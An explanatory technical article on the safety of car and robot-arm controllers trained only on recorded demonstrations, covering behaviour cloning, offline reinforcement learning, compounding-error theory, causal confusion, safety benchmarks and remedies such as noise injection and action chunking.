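# Safety of Vehicle and Robot-Arm Controllers Trained Only on Recorded Data

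## What a controller trained only on recorded data is

A controller is the function that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for steering and speed in a vehicle, or for joint and gripper movements in a robot arm. Machine-learning researchers also call it a policy. In many newer cars and arms, the controller is a neural network that its developers fit to a fixed set of recordings. Each recording, or demonstration log, pairs sensor readings with the actions taken at the time by a person driving, a person moving the arm by remote control (teleoperation), or an existing controller. When the fit is good enough, the developers freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and put the network into service.

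Developers train controllers on recorded data because trial and error with a real car is dangerous and slow, while recordings of competent driving already exist in large quantities. Training this way makes it harder to show that the controller is safe, because when training ends it has never operated the machine.

### A car and an arm

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the driving-research group KE:SAI, shows a typical arrangement for a vehicle. The network takes two front-camera images, one current and one a second old, together with the car's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. From these it computes a path for the next few seconds. A conventional tracking controller, with no learned components, then compares the car's motion with the path and sets steering and braking to reduce the difference. The process repeats with each new image.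 Training used about 1,800 hours of public driving recordings and took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

A good robot-arm example is the laboratory system in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which has two cheap six-jointed arms and a controller named ACT. A human operator moves a smaller pair of arms by hand, and the larger pair copies the motion. Fifty times a second, the system records images from four cameras and the joint positions of both pairs. The smaller arms' positions serve as the actions, because the gap between them and the larger arms' positions determines how hard the larger arms' motors push.

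Once trained, ACT takes the four images and the current joint positions and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of target positions for every joint. A simple feedback loop inside each motor tracks those targets. With about 50 demonstrations per task, or roughly ten minutes of data, the arms succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks such as slotting a battery into place.

Predicting in chunks reduces the number of separate predictions in a task, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up, but it can also delay reactions. At 50 steps a second, an arm that completes a 50-step chunk moves for one second based on a single observation. Zhao and colleagues reduced this delay by predicting a new chunk at every step and averaging all the predictions for the same instant, with weight $e^{-mi}$ on prediction $i$, counting from the oldest.

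Many newer arm controllers are vision-language-action models. Developers take a large network already trained on images and text and fine-tune it to output robot actions, so the controller can take an instruction in words along with the camera images. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a team's account of its entry to a household-robot contest, describes the π0 family of these models, in which a smaller "action expert" network generates the action chunks. One member, π0.5, came out in 2025 and is still a common starting point for fine-tuning.

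### How recordings become a controller

The usual method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Write $o_i$ for a recorded observation, $a_i$ for the action that the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. In its simplest form, training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\rVert^2 .$$

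The formula gives the average squared distance between the network's output and what the demonstrator did, taken over every recorded observation. The action $a_i$ can be a whole sequence of actions for an arm or a path for a car.

This formula has no term for collisions. An error of ten centimetres adds the same amount to the sum whether it moves the car toward an empty lane or toward a cyclist. The sum also covers only observations in the recordings, so it does not directly constrain the network's output for any other observation.

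Squared error also works poorly when several actions would be right. At a fork, some drivers go left and others right, and the output with the smallest average error runs between the two. KE:SAI therefore trained its path planner with flow matching, a generative method that can in principle represent several distinct paths and produce one of them. To handle variation between demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues used a second network during training to summarise the style of each demonstration in a variable $z$, with a penalty term that keeps $z$ close to a standard normal distribution. In use, the controller takes $z=0$.

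Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed dataset, but each record includes a reward, and the controller is trained to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward rather than imitate the demonstrator. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) identifies the key difficulty as distribution shift, meaning that the learned controller may encounter combinations of situation and action that the dataset hardly covers. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) applied the method at Toyota, with large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Because learning from penalties requires examples of failure, they collected these by running noisy and even random controllers in a simulator.

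Developers often first check a new controller by held-out scoring, which compares its outputs with recordings kept out of training. Zhao and colleagues used this method to choose which version of their network to run. The outputs in such a test don't affect what the network receives next, because the images are already recorded. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Srikanth Thirumalai of the robotaxi operator Waymo, compares replayed driving data to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but never responds to the car. But in closed loop, the controller's actions determine what it senses next, and small errors can compound. One closed-loop attempt at a task or route is called a rollout.

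### No practice in training, no learning in service

The phrase "no online interaction" has two meanings that people easily confuse. It can mean that the controller never acts on the machine or in a simulator during training. It can also mean that the controller's weights stay fixed while it is in service.

KE:SAI's driving network and ACT meet both conditions. So do 16 of the 18 arm controllers that Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested on simulated tabletop tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They marked those 16 as products of supervised fine-tuning, which for a robot policy means behaviour cloning. The other two, π-RL-130 and RIPT-VLA-7B, were trained further by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so they meet only the service condition. Fan and colleagues also had π0.5 make 1,600 simulated attempts, then retrained it to favour the safe successes over the unsafe ones. Its new weights can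 stay fixed in use, but it no longer meets both conditions because its training data now include the results of its own actions.

Toyota's controller is a borderline case. It did not act while it was learning, but its recordings came from other controllers acting in a simulator. Methods that adapt the policy during deployment, which Schoellig and colleagues mention briefly, are furthest from the definition. A controller that uses them does not meet the service condition, however it was first trained. If it was first trained by trial and error in a simulator, it meets neither condition.

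Evidence about one group may not apply to the other. Unlike a purely cloned controller, one that has practiced in a simulator has been trained on the consequences of its own mistakes, though only those the simulator could produce.

### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

The idea goes back to the 1980s. In the first well-known example, *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained a small network at Carnegie Mellon University on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than recordings of driving. The network's inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image, and its outputs represented 45 steering directions. It steered a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau was already considering training on a human's driving, and warned that a network would then also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

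A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned by watching a human drive for about five minutes. Pomerleau dropped the artificial scenes because they took hours to generate and differed enough from real roads to cause poor driving. For instance, a network trained on gentle artificial curves failed on a sharp real one. To supply the examples of recovery that the human's driving lacked, the software made seven copies of each camera image shifted to the left and seven shifted to the right, in 25-centimetre steps, and corrected the steering label for each. The van then drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

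Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated this on a larger scale in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network to map one front-camera image to a steering command, using the squared-error loss above and shifted images with corrected labels. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, 98 percent still means one takeover every five minutes. NVIDIA later gave a figure of about 500 kilometres of highway between disengagements for a newer version, and suggested using such a network as one layer in a system with other sensors and maps.

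This approach, or something close to it, is now in use on public roads, but it is hard to establish how close. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Tesla and the London company Wayve both use end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. An end-to-end driver may be trained by cloning, by reinforcement learning in a simulator or by both, so the label is not enough to establish whether either company's controller was trained only on recordings. Waymo's post describes closed-loop simulation as essential for reinforcement learning, which suggests that Waymo's driver was not trained on recordings alone. NVIDIA has published the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 1, but KE:SAI points out that neither the 80,000 hours of training data nor the training recipe was released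 with them.

Often one developer trains a general vision-language-action model for robot arms and another fine-tunes it on demonstrations of its own tasks. A firm that fine-tunes a model for a workplace inherits the effects of all the base model's training, including any reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model may also handle only some of the tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* uses an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, for 14 tasks, because the agent could solve some tasks that the fine-tuned π0.5 could not.

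### Finishing the task is not the same as being safe

If a robot arm is told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can, the bottle may fall when the arm lifts the can. A conventional test still scores this as a success if the can reaches the plate. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks of this sort for *SafeStage* and ran four pretrained controllers on them. The controllers finished the task in 34 percent of rollouts, and about 71 percent of those successes involved a safety violation, meaning a defined harmful event that the evaluators count separately from task success. Adding a warning to the instruction hardly helped. When the prompt described the exact hazard, the controllers finished fewer tasks and the unsafe share of successes rose slightly, to 73 percent.

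Luo and colleagues designed every scene to contain a trap, so the 71 percent figure does not estimate what happens in an ordinary kitchen. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they added safety checks to two existing sets of tasks without changing the tasks. Their limits included 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for any object the arm should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for certain carried objects. Fifteen controllers finished more than 90 percent of the tabletop tasks but broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of rollouts. On the kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56 percent of successes were unsafe. Fan and colleagues also compared five kitchen controllers on the same starting conditions. Success ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe rollouts stayed near 50 percent.

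Some of these violations are minor, such as a jar moving six millimetres. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every controller broke a limit, which may reflect the task or the limit more than the controllers. The simulated scenes also contained no people. But the pattern also appears outside simulation. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 200 teleoperated demonstrations and ran it 40 times on a real arm. It put the object in the box 26 times, but in 4 of those the object slipped or was dropped too early and landed in the box anyway.

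Their explanation is that training rewards matching actions or reaching the goal, and success tests often ignore contact force and disturbed objects. Reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee careful behaviour. In the tabletop test, the two controllers trained with it were safe in 76 and 78 percent of rollouts, within the range of the cloned controllers. Two controllers are enough to show this, but too few to compare the methods.

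### Why the evidence has to come first

A frozen controller will repeat a fault until someone replaces its weights, whereas one that keeps learning in service might in principle correct the fault after encountering it. Developers therefore have to make the case for a frozen controller's safety before release. Freezing also helps them do this, because the network they test is the same one that goes into service, although the conditions it meets there can differ from those in the tests.

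Engineers still have to test the network because inspecting it does not yet tell them enough about how it will behave. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is hard to look inside the system and see how it reaches its decisions. In narrower cases, engineers can prove mathematically that a network respects certain limits. They can do this if the demonstrator is a controller that optimises against a known model of the machine and they build in a margin for the network's copying error. They have no such model for a human demonstrator or a stream of camera images.

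The remaining evidence comes from the system's behaviour, which depends on conditions. Developers therefore specify the roads, weather, speeds, objects and lighting in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The training data should cover that domain, but a condition such as "rain" includes both drizzle and a cloudburst, and the recordings may contain plenty of one and almost none of the other. Some gaps are deliberate and therefore known, but nobody lists the situations that never occurred during recording. Bojarski and colleagues, for example, kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, so they knew that their network had no examples of changing lanes and excluded lane changes from its road score.

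## Why small errors grow once the controller acts

In closed loop, a slightly wrong action can take the machine into situations the recordings cover less well, which makes the next action more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error. How fast the error grows depends mainly on whether anything brings the machine back to situations the recordings cover well.

### Counting mistakes

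Ross and Bagnell gave the classic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, every action is either right or wrong, and the controller errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $\varepsilon T$.

In the worst case, the controller is lost after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, because the controller must get the previous $t-1$ steps right. It then costs $T-t+1$ steps, counting step $t$ itself. Adding up over all possible first mistakes gives

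$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2 .$$

A controller that acts 20 times a second for 10 seconds takes $T=200$ actions. If the chance of a mistake at each step is $\varepsilon=0.001$ and mistakes are independent, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. If it never recovers from the first mistake, it makes about 20 on average. In that case, about 82 percent of runs contain no mistake, and the other 18 percent are wrong for about half their length. Doubling the run to 20 seconds doubles the average to 0.4 if mistakes are independent, but raises it to about 70 if the controller never recovers.

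Most real mistakes fall between these extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) covers these cases by defining $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. In the example, this limit would be 1 if the expert could always undo a mistake with five bad steps.

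But in this formula $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the controller itself reaches, and recordings of the expert don't show that rate. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the controller reaches.

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task on which the extra cost does grow with $T^2$. Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that behaviour cloning would solve this task perfectly after one demonstration. The example shows how badly a controller with a given error rate could do, but it doesn't show that cloning would produce such a controller.

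They then proved a stronger result for tasks with a finite number of states, $S$, where the expert may act differently at each time step. With $N$ demonstrations, no learner can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $ST^2/N$, even if it can consult the expert while acting. The learner can only guess in a state it never saw during training, and a wrong guess adds to the shortfall at every remaining step.

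### When the error is a distance

Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, so a controller almost never matches the expert exactly. What matters is whether its small deviations shrink or grow. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the intended path at step $t$, and suppose that every action adds an error of 1 mm:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+1\text{ mm},\qquad x_0=0 .$$

| Factor $a$ | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
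|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.3 mm | 9.95 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 98 mm | 1.16 m |

With $a=1.1$, the deviation passes a metre within 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second, while with $a=0.9$ it never reaches 1 cm, however long the run. The action error is the same in every row, so comparing individual actions with the expert's would not distinguish the three cases. A half-second test would hardly distinguish them either.

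Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away, as they do with $a=0.9$. If the machine alone multiplies a deviation by $m$, and the controller adds a correction $kx_t$, then $a=m+k$, so a controller can stabilise an unstable machine or destabilise a stable one. For example, a machine with $m=0.9$ is stable on its own, but a controller with $k=-2$ makes the factor $-1.1$, and the machine swings from side to side, further each time.

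### A stable machine and a stable expert are not enough

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learned controller can do this even under conditions that look safe. In their setting, disturbances die away exponentially both when the machine is left alone and when the expert controls it. The machine and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the recordings contain no noise. For some tasks of this kind,

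$$\text{error in operation}\;\ge\;C\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the scale of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own situations after $n$ demonstrations, $C$ is a constant, and $c$ is an upper limit that depends on how sharply the controller may respond. For $T=200$, the factor $1.05^T$ is about 17,000.

The proof uses two machines that nobody could tell apart from the recordings. Near the target, two numbers $x$ and $y$ describe the state. With the free parameter in the construction set to 0.4, the machines behave as follows before any control:

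- Machine A: $x' = 1.4x+0.6y$ and $y'=-0.6x+0.2y$
- Machine B: $x' = -0.9x+0.6y$ and $y'=0.2y$

Left alone, both machines settle to zero. In machine A, $x$ would grow by itself, but it drives $y$ in the opposite direction, and $y$ pulls $x$ back. The expert cancels the $0.6y$ term in both machines. Near the target, every recording has $x=0$, so the recordings include this cancellation but not how the expert responds to a nonzero $x$.

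A controller that copies the cancellation removes what kept $x$ from growing in machine A. If it responds to $x$ with a correction $kx$, then each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4+k$ in machine A and $-0.9+k$ in machine B. Shrinking $x$ requires $k$ between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$ in A, but between $-0.1$ and $1.9$ in B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, $k=-0.25$, still enlarges $x$ by 15 percent per step in either machine, so 1 mm becomes about 1.1 m after 50 steps. The initial error in $x$ comes from another region, where the expert's actions follow a curved function that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly.

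Sending no commands would have kept both machines stable but would not have imitated the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system, random commands led to smaller final errors than any learned controller did. For plain behaviour cloning, the error in operation rose during training while the error on held-out data fell.

The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. It applies to controllers whose actions depend smoothly on the current state alone, with any randomness being the same in every state. As a worst-case result, it proves that such tasks exist but does not show how many real driving or assembly tasks resemble them.

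An engineer who knows the machine's dynamics can limit compounding error by considering only controllers that keep the machine stable. Ordinary cloning has only limited compounding error if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's path. Controllers that execute action chunks, respond abruptly or vary their randomness with the state can also avoid the error growth in this particular construction.

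If the machine is unstable, changing the type of controller no longer helps. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some unstable systems with enough state variables, errors grow as $2^T$ whatever controller the learner produces. Designers have to change the data instead, for instance by injecting noise while the expert demonstrates.

Robot arms often have an advantage here. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, note that an arm that receives position commands usually counts as stable, because fast low-level controllers pull it toward each commanded position. ACT's arms work this way. But this stability covers only the arm's own motion. If the arm moves a can that a bottle is leaning on, the bottle will still fall.

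A car does not return to its lane on its own. If it points one degree off course at 20 metres per second and the steering stays straight, it drifts about 35 cm sideways every second. A tracking controller like the one in KE:SAI's system brings the car back to the path the network predicted, but the car will still leave the lane if that path does.

### When a longer task is no harder to clone

An earlier result seems to point the other way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions the length of the task has no harmful effect on behaviour cloning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned controller's shortfall in total reward, compared with the expert, is at most

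$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different controllers that training could choose from. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If the only reward is one point for finishing, a longer task is no harder. If there is a reward at every step, $R$ grows with $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

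Foster and colleagues analyze whole runs instead of single steps in their proof. The controller and the expert pass through the same states until the controller first departs from the expert's actions, so the probability of a departure is the same on the expert's run as on the controller's. A run loses at most $R$ if there is a departure and nothing otherwise. They then show that the probability of a departure falls in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of the length of the run.

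A per-step error rate doesn't show whether the controller recovers from its mistakes. In the 20 Hz example, $\varepsilon=0.001$ could mean isolated mistakes scattered over all runs, so that 18 percent of runs contain at least one. It could also mean that one run in a thousand is wrong from start to finish. The expected number of wrong steps per run is then 0.2, even though the controller never recovers in that run.

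The result has several conditions:

- The training loss must be the logarithmic loss, which rewards giving high probability to the recorded actions.
- The expert must be deterministic, and the network must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The same network must act at every step. If a separate function handles each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns, which is the setting of the lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues.

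Human demonstrators can act differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that, for such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ when there is a reward at every step, although a condition similar to recoverability can prevent this. They also tested cloning on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with an expert trained by reinforcement learning. After they adjusted the rewards for length, the shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the runs got longer.

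The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Foster and colleagues' argument applies only if the controller chooses exactly the expert's action with high probability, which is possible when it has only a few joystick moves to choose from. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that with a continuous steering angle, a learner can come within about $1/n$ of the right value and still never match it exactly. Every run then departs from the expert's actions, and the bound guarantees only that the shortfall is at most $R$, which was already certain.

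Dividing the steering range into bins makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces rounding errors, which can also grow exponentially. The walker had continuous actions and did not deteriorate on longer runs. This is consistent with Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, which shows exponential error growth for some continuous tasks, not all.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

In all these calculations, the controller starts out nearly right. A controller can also match the recordings almost perfectly by relying on a cue that stops working once the controller acts.

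de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera view that includes a light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes when the light is on will agree with nearly all the recordings. On the road, nobody else is pressing the brake, so the light stays off and the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. The network has treated an effect of braking as its cause, which is what researchers mean by causal confusion.

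Giving a controller more information can make it worse. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs for several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also reproduced results from another team's driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions scored better on held-out data than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, but this network also needed more human interventions.

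The most common wrong cue is the controller's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. A controller that repeats the last action never drives off in closed loop. On a 50-second recording at 20 steps a second, however, it is wrong only at the step where the expert switches from brake to throttle. That is one error in 1,000, the same $\varepsilon$ as in the earlier example.

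Wen and colleagues propose that this copycat problem arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer past actions from its inputs. Both conditions are common in driving and manipulation, because motion is usually smooth and two successive images show much of it. Leaving past actions out of the inputs is therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

To look for copying, Wen and colleagues measured how well a second network could predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated control tasks they tested, the cloned controller's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On the humanoid task, the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller for the clone. Controllers that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn less reward. In one run, a walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement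 when it should have bent.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have called this shortcut "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion". It can have serious consequences at speed. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes copycat controllers that brake late for a pedestrian or don't brake at all.

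A stopped car can get stuck through a version of this problem called the inertia problem, which doesn't require any deviation to grow. In recordings, a car that is standing still usually remains still at the next step, so the network links low speed with no throttle. Once the car stops, the network applies no throttle, which keeps the speed at zero, so the network continues to apply none.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured this in the CARLA driving simulator. They classified a failure as inertia if the car stood without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of attempts that failed this way rose as they added training data. Most of their best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100, because the extra hours were mostly more of the same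 ordinary driving.

Training the network to also estimate its speed from the image reduced the problem. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. Two controllers that differed only in the random seed used in training also failed in different ways. One collided more often, and the other stopped needlessly.

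These shortcuts remain a problem in 2026. KE:SAI designed its training stages around two of them. A network that receives the car's speed may keep that speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down, and one that receives target points may steer toward a point even when it lies off the road.

Robot-arm controllers have similar problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists controllers that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and vision-language-action models that barely react when the instruction changes. It adds that each problem has so far needed its own fix or burdensome consultation with the expert during operation, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Researchers also disagree about whether to call the cause causal confusion or a distribution shift that feedback produces.

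### Overvaluing actions that nobody recorded

Offline reinforcement learning can avoid some of these problems, but it has to estimate the consequences of actions, and its estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the data.

Noguchi and Yamamoto use a common arrangement in which one network, the critic, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Another network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate toward

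$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next recorded situation, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The action $a'$ is the one that the current actor would choose in $s'$, and it may be an action that nobody took there.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate then favours overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate paths are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The formula for $y$ passes part of this excess back to earlier situations, so their estimates become too high as well. This spread happens during training, whereas compounding error builds up as the machine moves.

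A controller that learned by trial and error would take the overvalued path, perhaps collide, and lower its estimate, but with a fixed dataset that correction never happens. The usual remedies keep the controller close to recorded behaviour or deliberately make the estimates pessimistic. Noguchi and Yamamoto's simulated failures also help, because they give the critic data on the outcomes of many bad actions, and recordings of careful human driving contain little such data.

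## What training on fixed data can do about it

Developers can reduce these errors without letting the controller practise. They can record mistakes along with their corrections, have the controller predict several actions at once, or replace plain imitation with an objective that accounts for rewards and harm. How well each method works depends largely on whether the machine is stable and on what the recordings contain.

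### Recording recoveries

A skilled driver rarely drifts toward the kerb, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of steering back. DAgger fills this gap by running the learned controller and collecting corrections from the expert. But *Adaptor* (2026), a paper on assisted teleoperation, notes that this heavily burdens the expert and can put the hardware in hazardous situations. DAgger also requires the controller to act during training.

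Noise injection produces similar examples while the expert stays in charge. Software adds small random disturbances to the machine's commands, and the expert corrects the deviations they cause. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces the technique to DART, a 2017 method that matches the noise to the errors the trained controller is likely to make. *Ruka-v2* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot hand, added Gaussian noise to the joints of the hand and its arm while operators recorded about 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks, such as opening a music box. People correct such disturbances naturally, so the recordings included recoveries without the operators needing extra instructions.

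Random noise often perturbs movements that hardly affect the task. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) instead uses a small network that modifies the operator's commands and learns by reinforcement learning during the session. The network is trained to help, but its value estimates are poor early on, so it steers the robot into awkward positions from which the operator has to recover. This is another borderline case because the final controller can learn from recordings alone, but the network was already learning and acting on the robot when people made those recordings.

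Developers can also create recovery examples from existing recordings, as Pomerleau and NVIDIA did with shifted camera images. Those images are only approximate, because moving a real camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones. For robot arms, *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) alters the recorded joint readings instead. Training compares only the later part of the predicted motion with the demonstration, which leaves the earlier part free to bring the arm back to the demonstrated motion. This made three types of network more robust on 51 simulated tasks. However, the demonstrations do not show whether the path back is free of obstacles.

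A simulator can supply examples of recovery from larger mistakes. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a system for generating robot training data, software pushes a simulated arm off course or makes a grasp fail. A scripted expert with exact knowledge of the scene then finishes the task. ARSTAG leaves the disturbance out of the training data, so the controller does not learn to repeat the mistake. It also keeps only the attempts that the expert completes, so the data contain no situations from which the expert failed to recover.

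On a real machine, safety limits the size of the disturbance. Engineers can make a car drift a few centimetres on an empty road and record how the driver corrects it, but steering the car toward a cyclist to record the swerve would be too dangerous.

### Predicting several actions at once

Zhang and colleagues proved that action chunks prevent exponential error growth if the machine is stable on its own, the chunks are long enough, and the controller executes them without reacting to new observations. A controller that predicts 16 actions but executes only the first before predicting again does not get this protection.

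A machine from the previous section shows why. Without control, its deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, but a controller that adds a correction of −2 times the deviation changes the factor to −1.1. If the controller's chunks suit a slightly different machine, on which the same correction would give a factor of −0.5, each chunk contains corrections of −2, 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, times the deviation at the start. After ten steps on the real machine, the deviation is down to about 0.15 of its initial size, because the corrections fade and the machine is stable on its own. Recalculating the correction at every step would have increased the deviation to 2.6 times its initial size.

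If the chunks are long enough, the total squared error in operation is at most a constant times the error in situations the expert encountered, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe how strongly the machine and the controller respond to deviations. The proof assumes that the chunks would stabilise some machine, not necessarily the real one, but ordinary training does not enforce this.

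Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated arm that hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not stable on its own, chunking made the results far worse. If a deviation grows by 10 percent per step, it becomes 2.6 times as large over a ten-step chunk before the controller can respond.

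For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues proved a second result about noise injection. It requires that the expert keeps the machine stable and that the machine, the expert and the learned controller all respond smoothly. If the noise has size $\sigma$, below a limit that depends on this smoothness, then

$$\text{error in operation}\;\le\;C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the recordings},$$

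where $T$ is the length of the task and $C$ does not depend on it. The error can therefore grow in proportion to $T$, but not exponentially. In the earlier example of two machines that nobody could tell apart, noise would push $x$ away from zero, and the recordings would then show how the expert corrects it.

The method works only if the recordings store the action the expert commanded, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy commands severely hurt performance at a noise level where training on the clean commands improved it. The theorem also assumes that half the recordings contain no noise, because noise shifts the path away from the expert's normal one. In the experiments, a single round of noisy data collection did about as well as DAgger and DART, which use repeated rounds.

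The experts in these experiments were trained networks that responded immediately to the current state. Human operators respond with a delay, which the theorem does not cover. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots.

Chunking slows the controller's reactions. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres during a 0.4-second chunk, and any computing delay adds to this distance. The slower reaction may matter little for an arm working in a still scene, but it matters much more near people or in traffic. Chunks longer than the theorem requires slow reactions further and add little stability.

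### Learning from rewards in a fixed dataset

A controller that imitates well also copies its demonstrator's poor decisions. Offline reinforcement learning can favour the better actions in the data, provided it does not choose unrecorded actions whose value it has overestimated. The usual safeguard is pessimism, which means treating unrecorded actions as bad, or at least never relying on estimates of their value. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimates for such actions.

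Implicit Q-learning never uses those estimates. It trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate how well the better recorded actions in situation $s$ turn out. With $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ for each recorded action, training minimises the average of

$$\ell_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\(1-\tau)u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } 0.5<\tau<1 .$$

Suppose a situation has ten recorded actions, nine worth 0 points and one worth 10. An ordinary average would give $V=1$, but $\tau=0.9$ gives $V=5$, because errors get nine times as much weight when $V$ is below an action's value as when it is above. The critic's target becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$, so training never has to evaluate an action missing from the data. The controller then learns by behaviour cloning, with each recorded action weighted by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours better actions.

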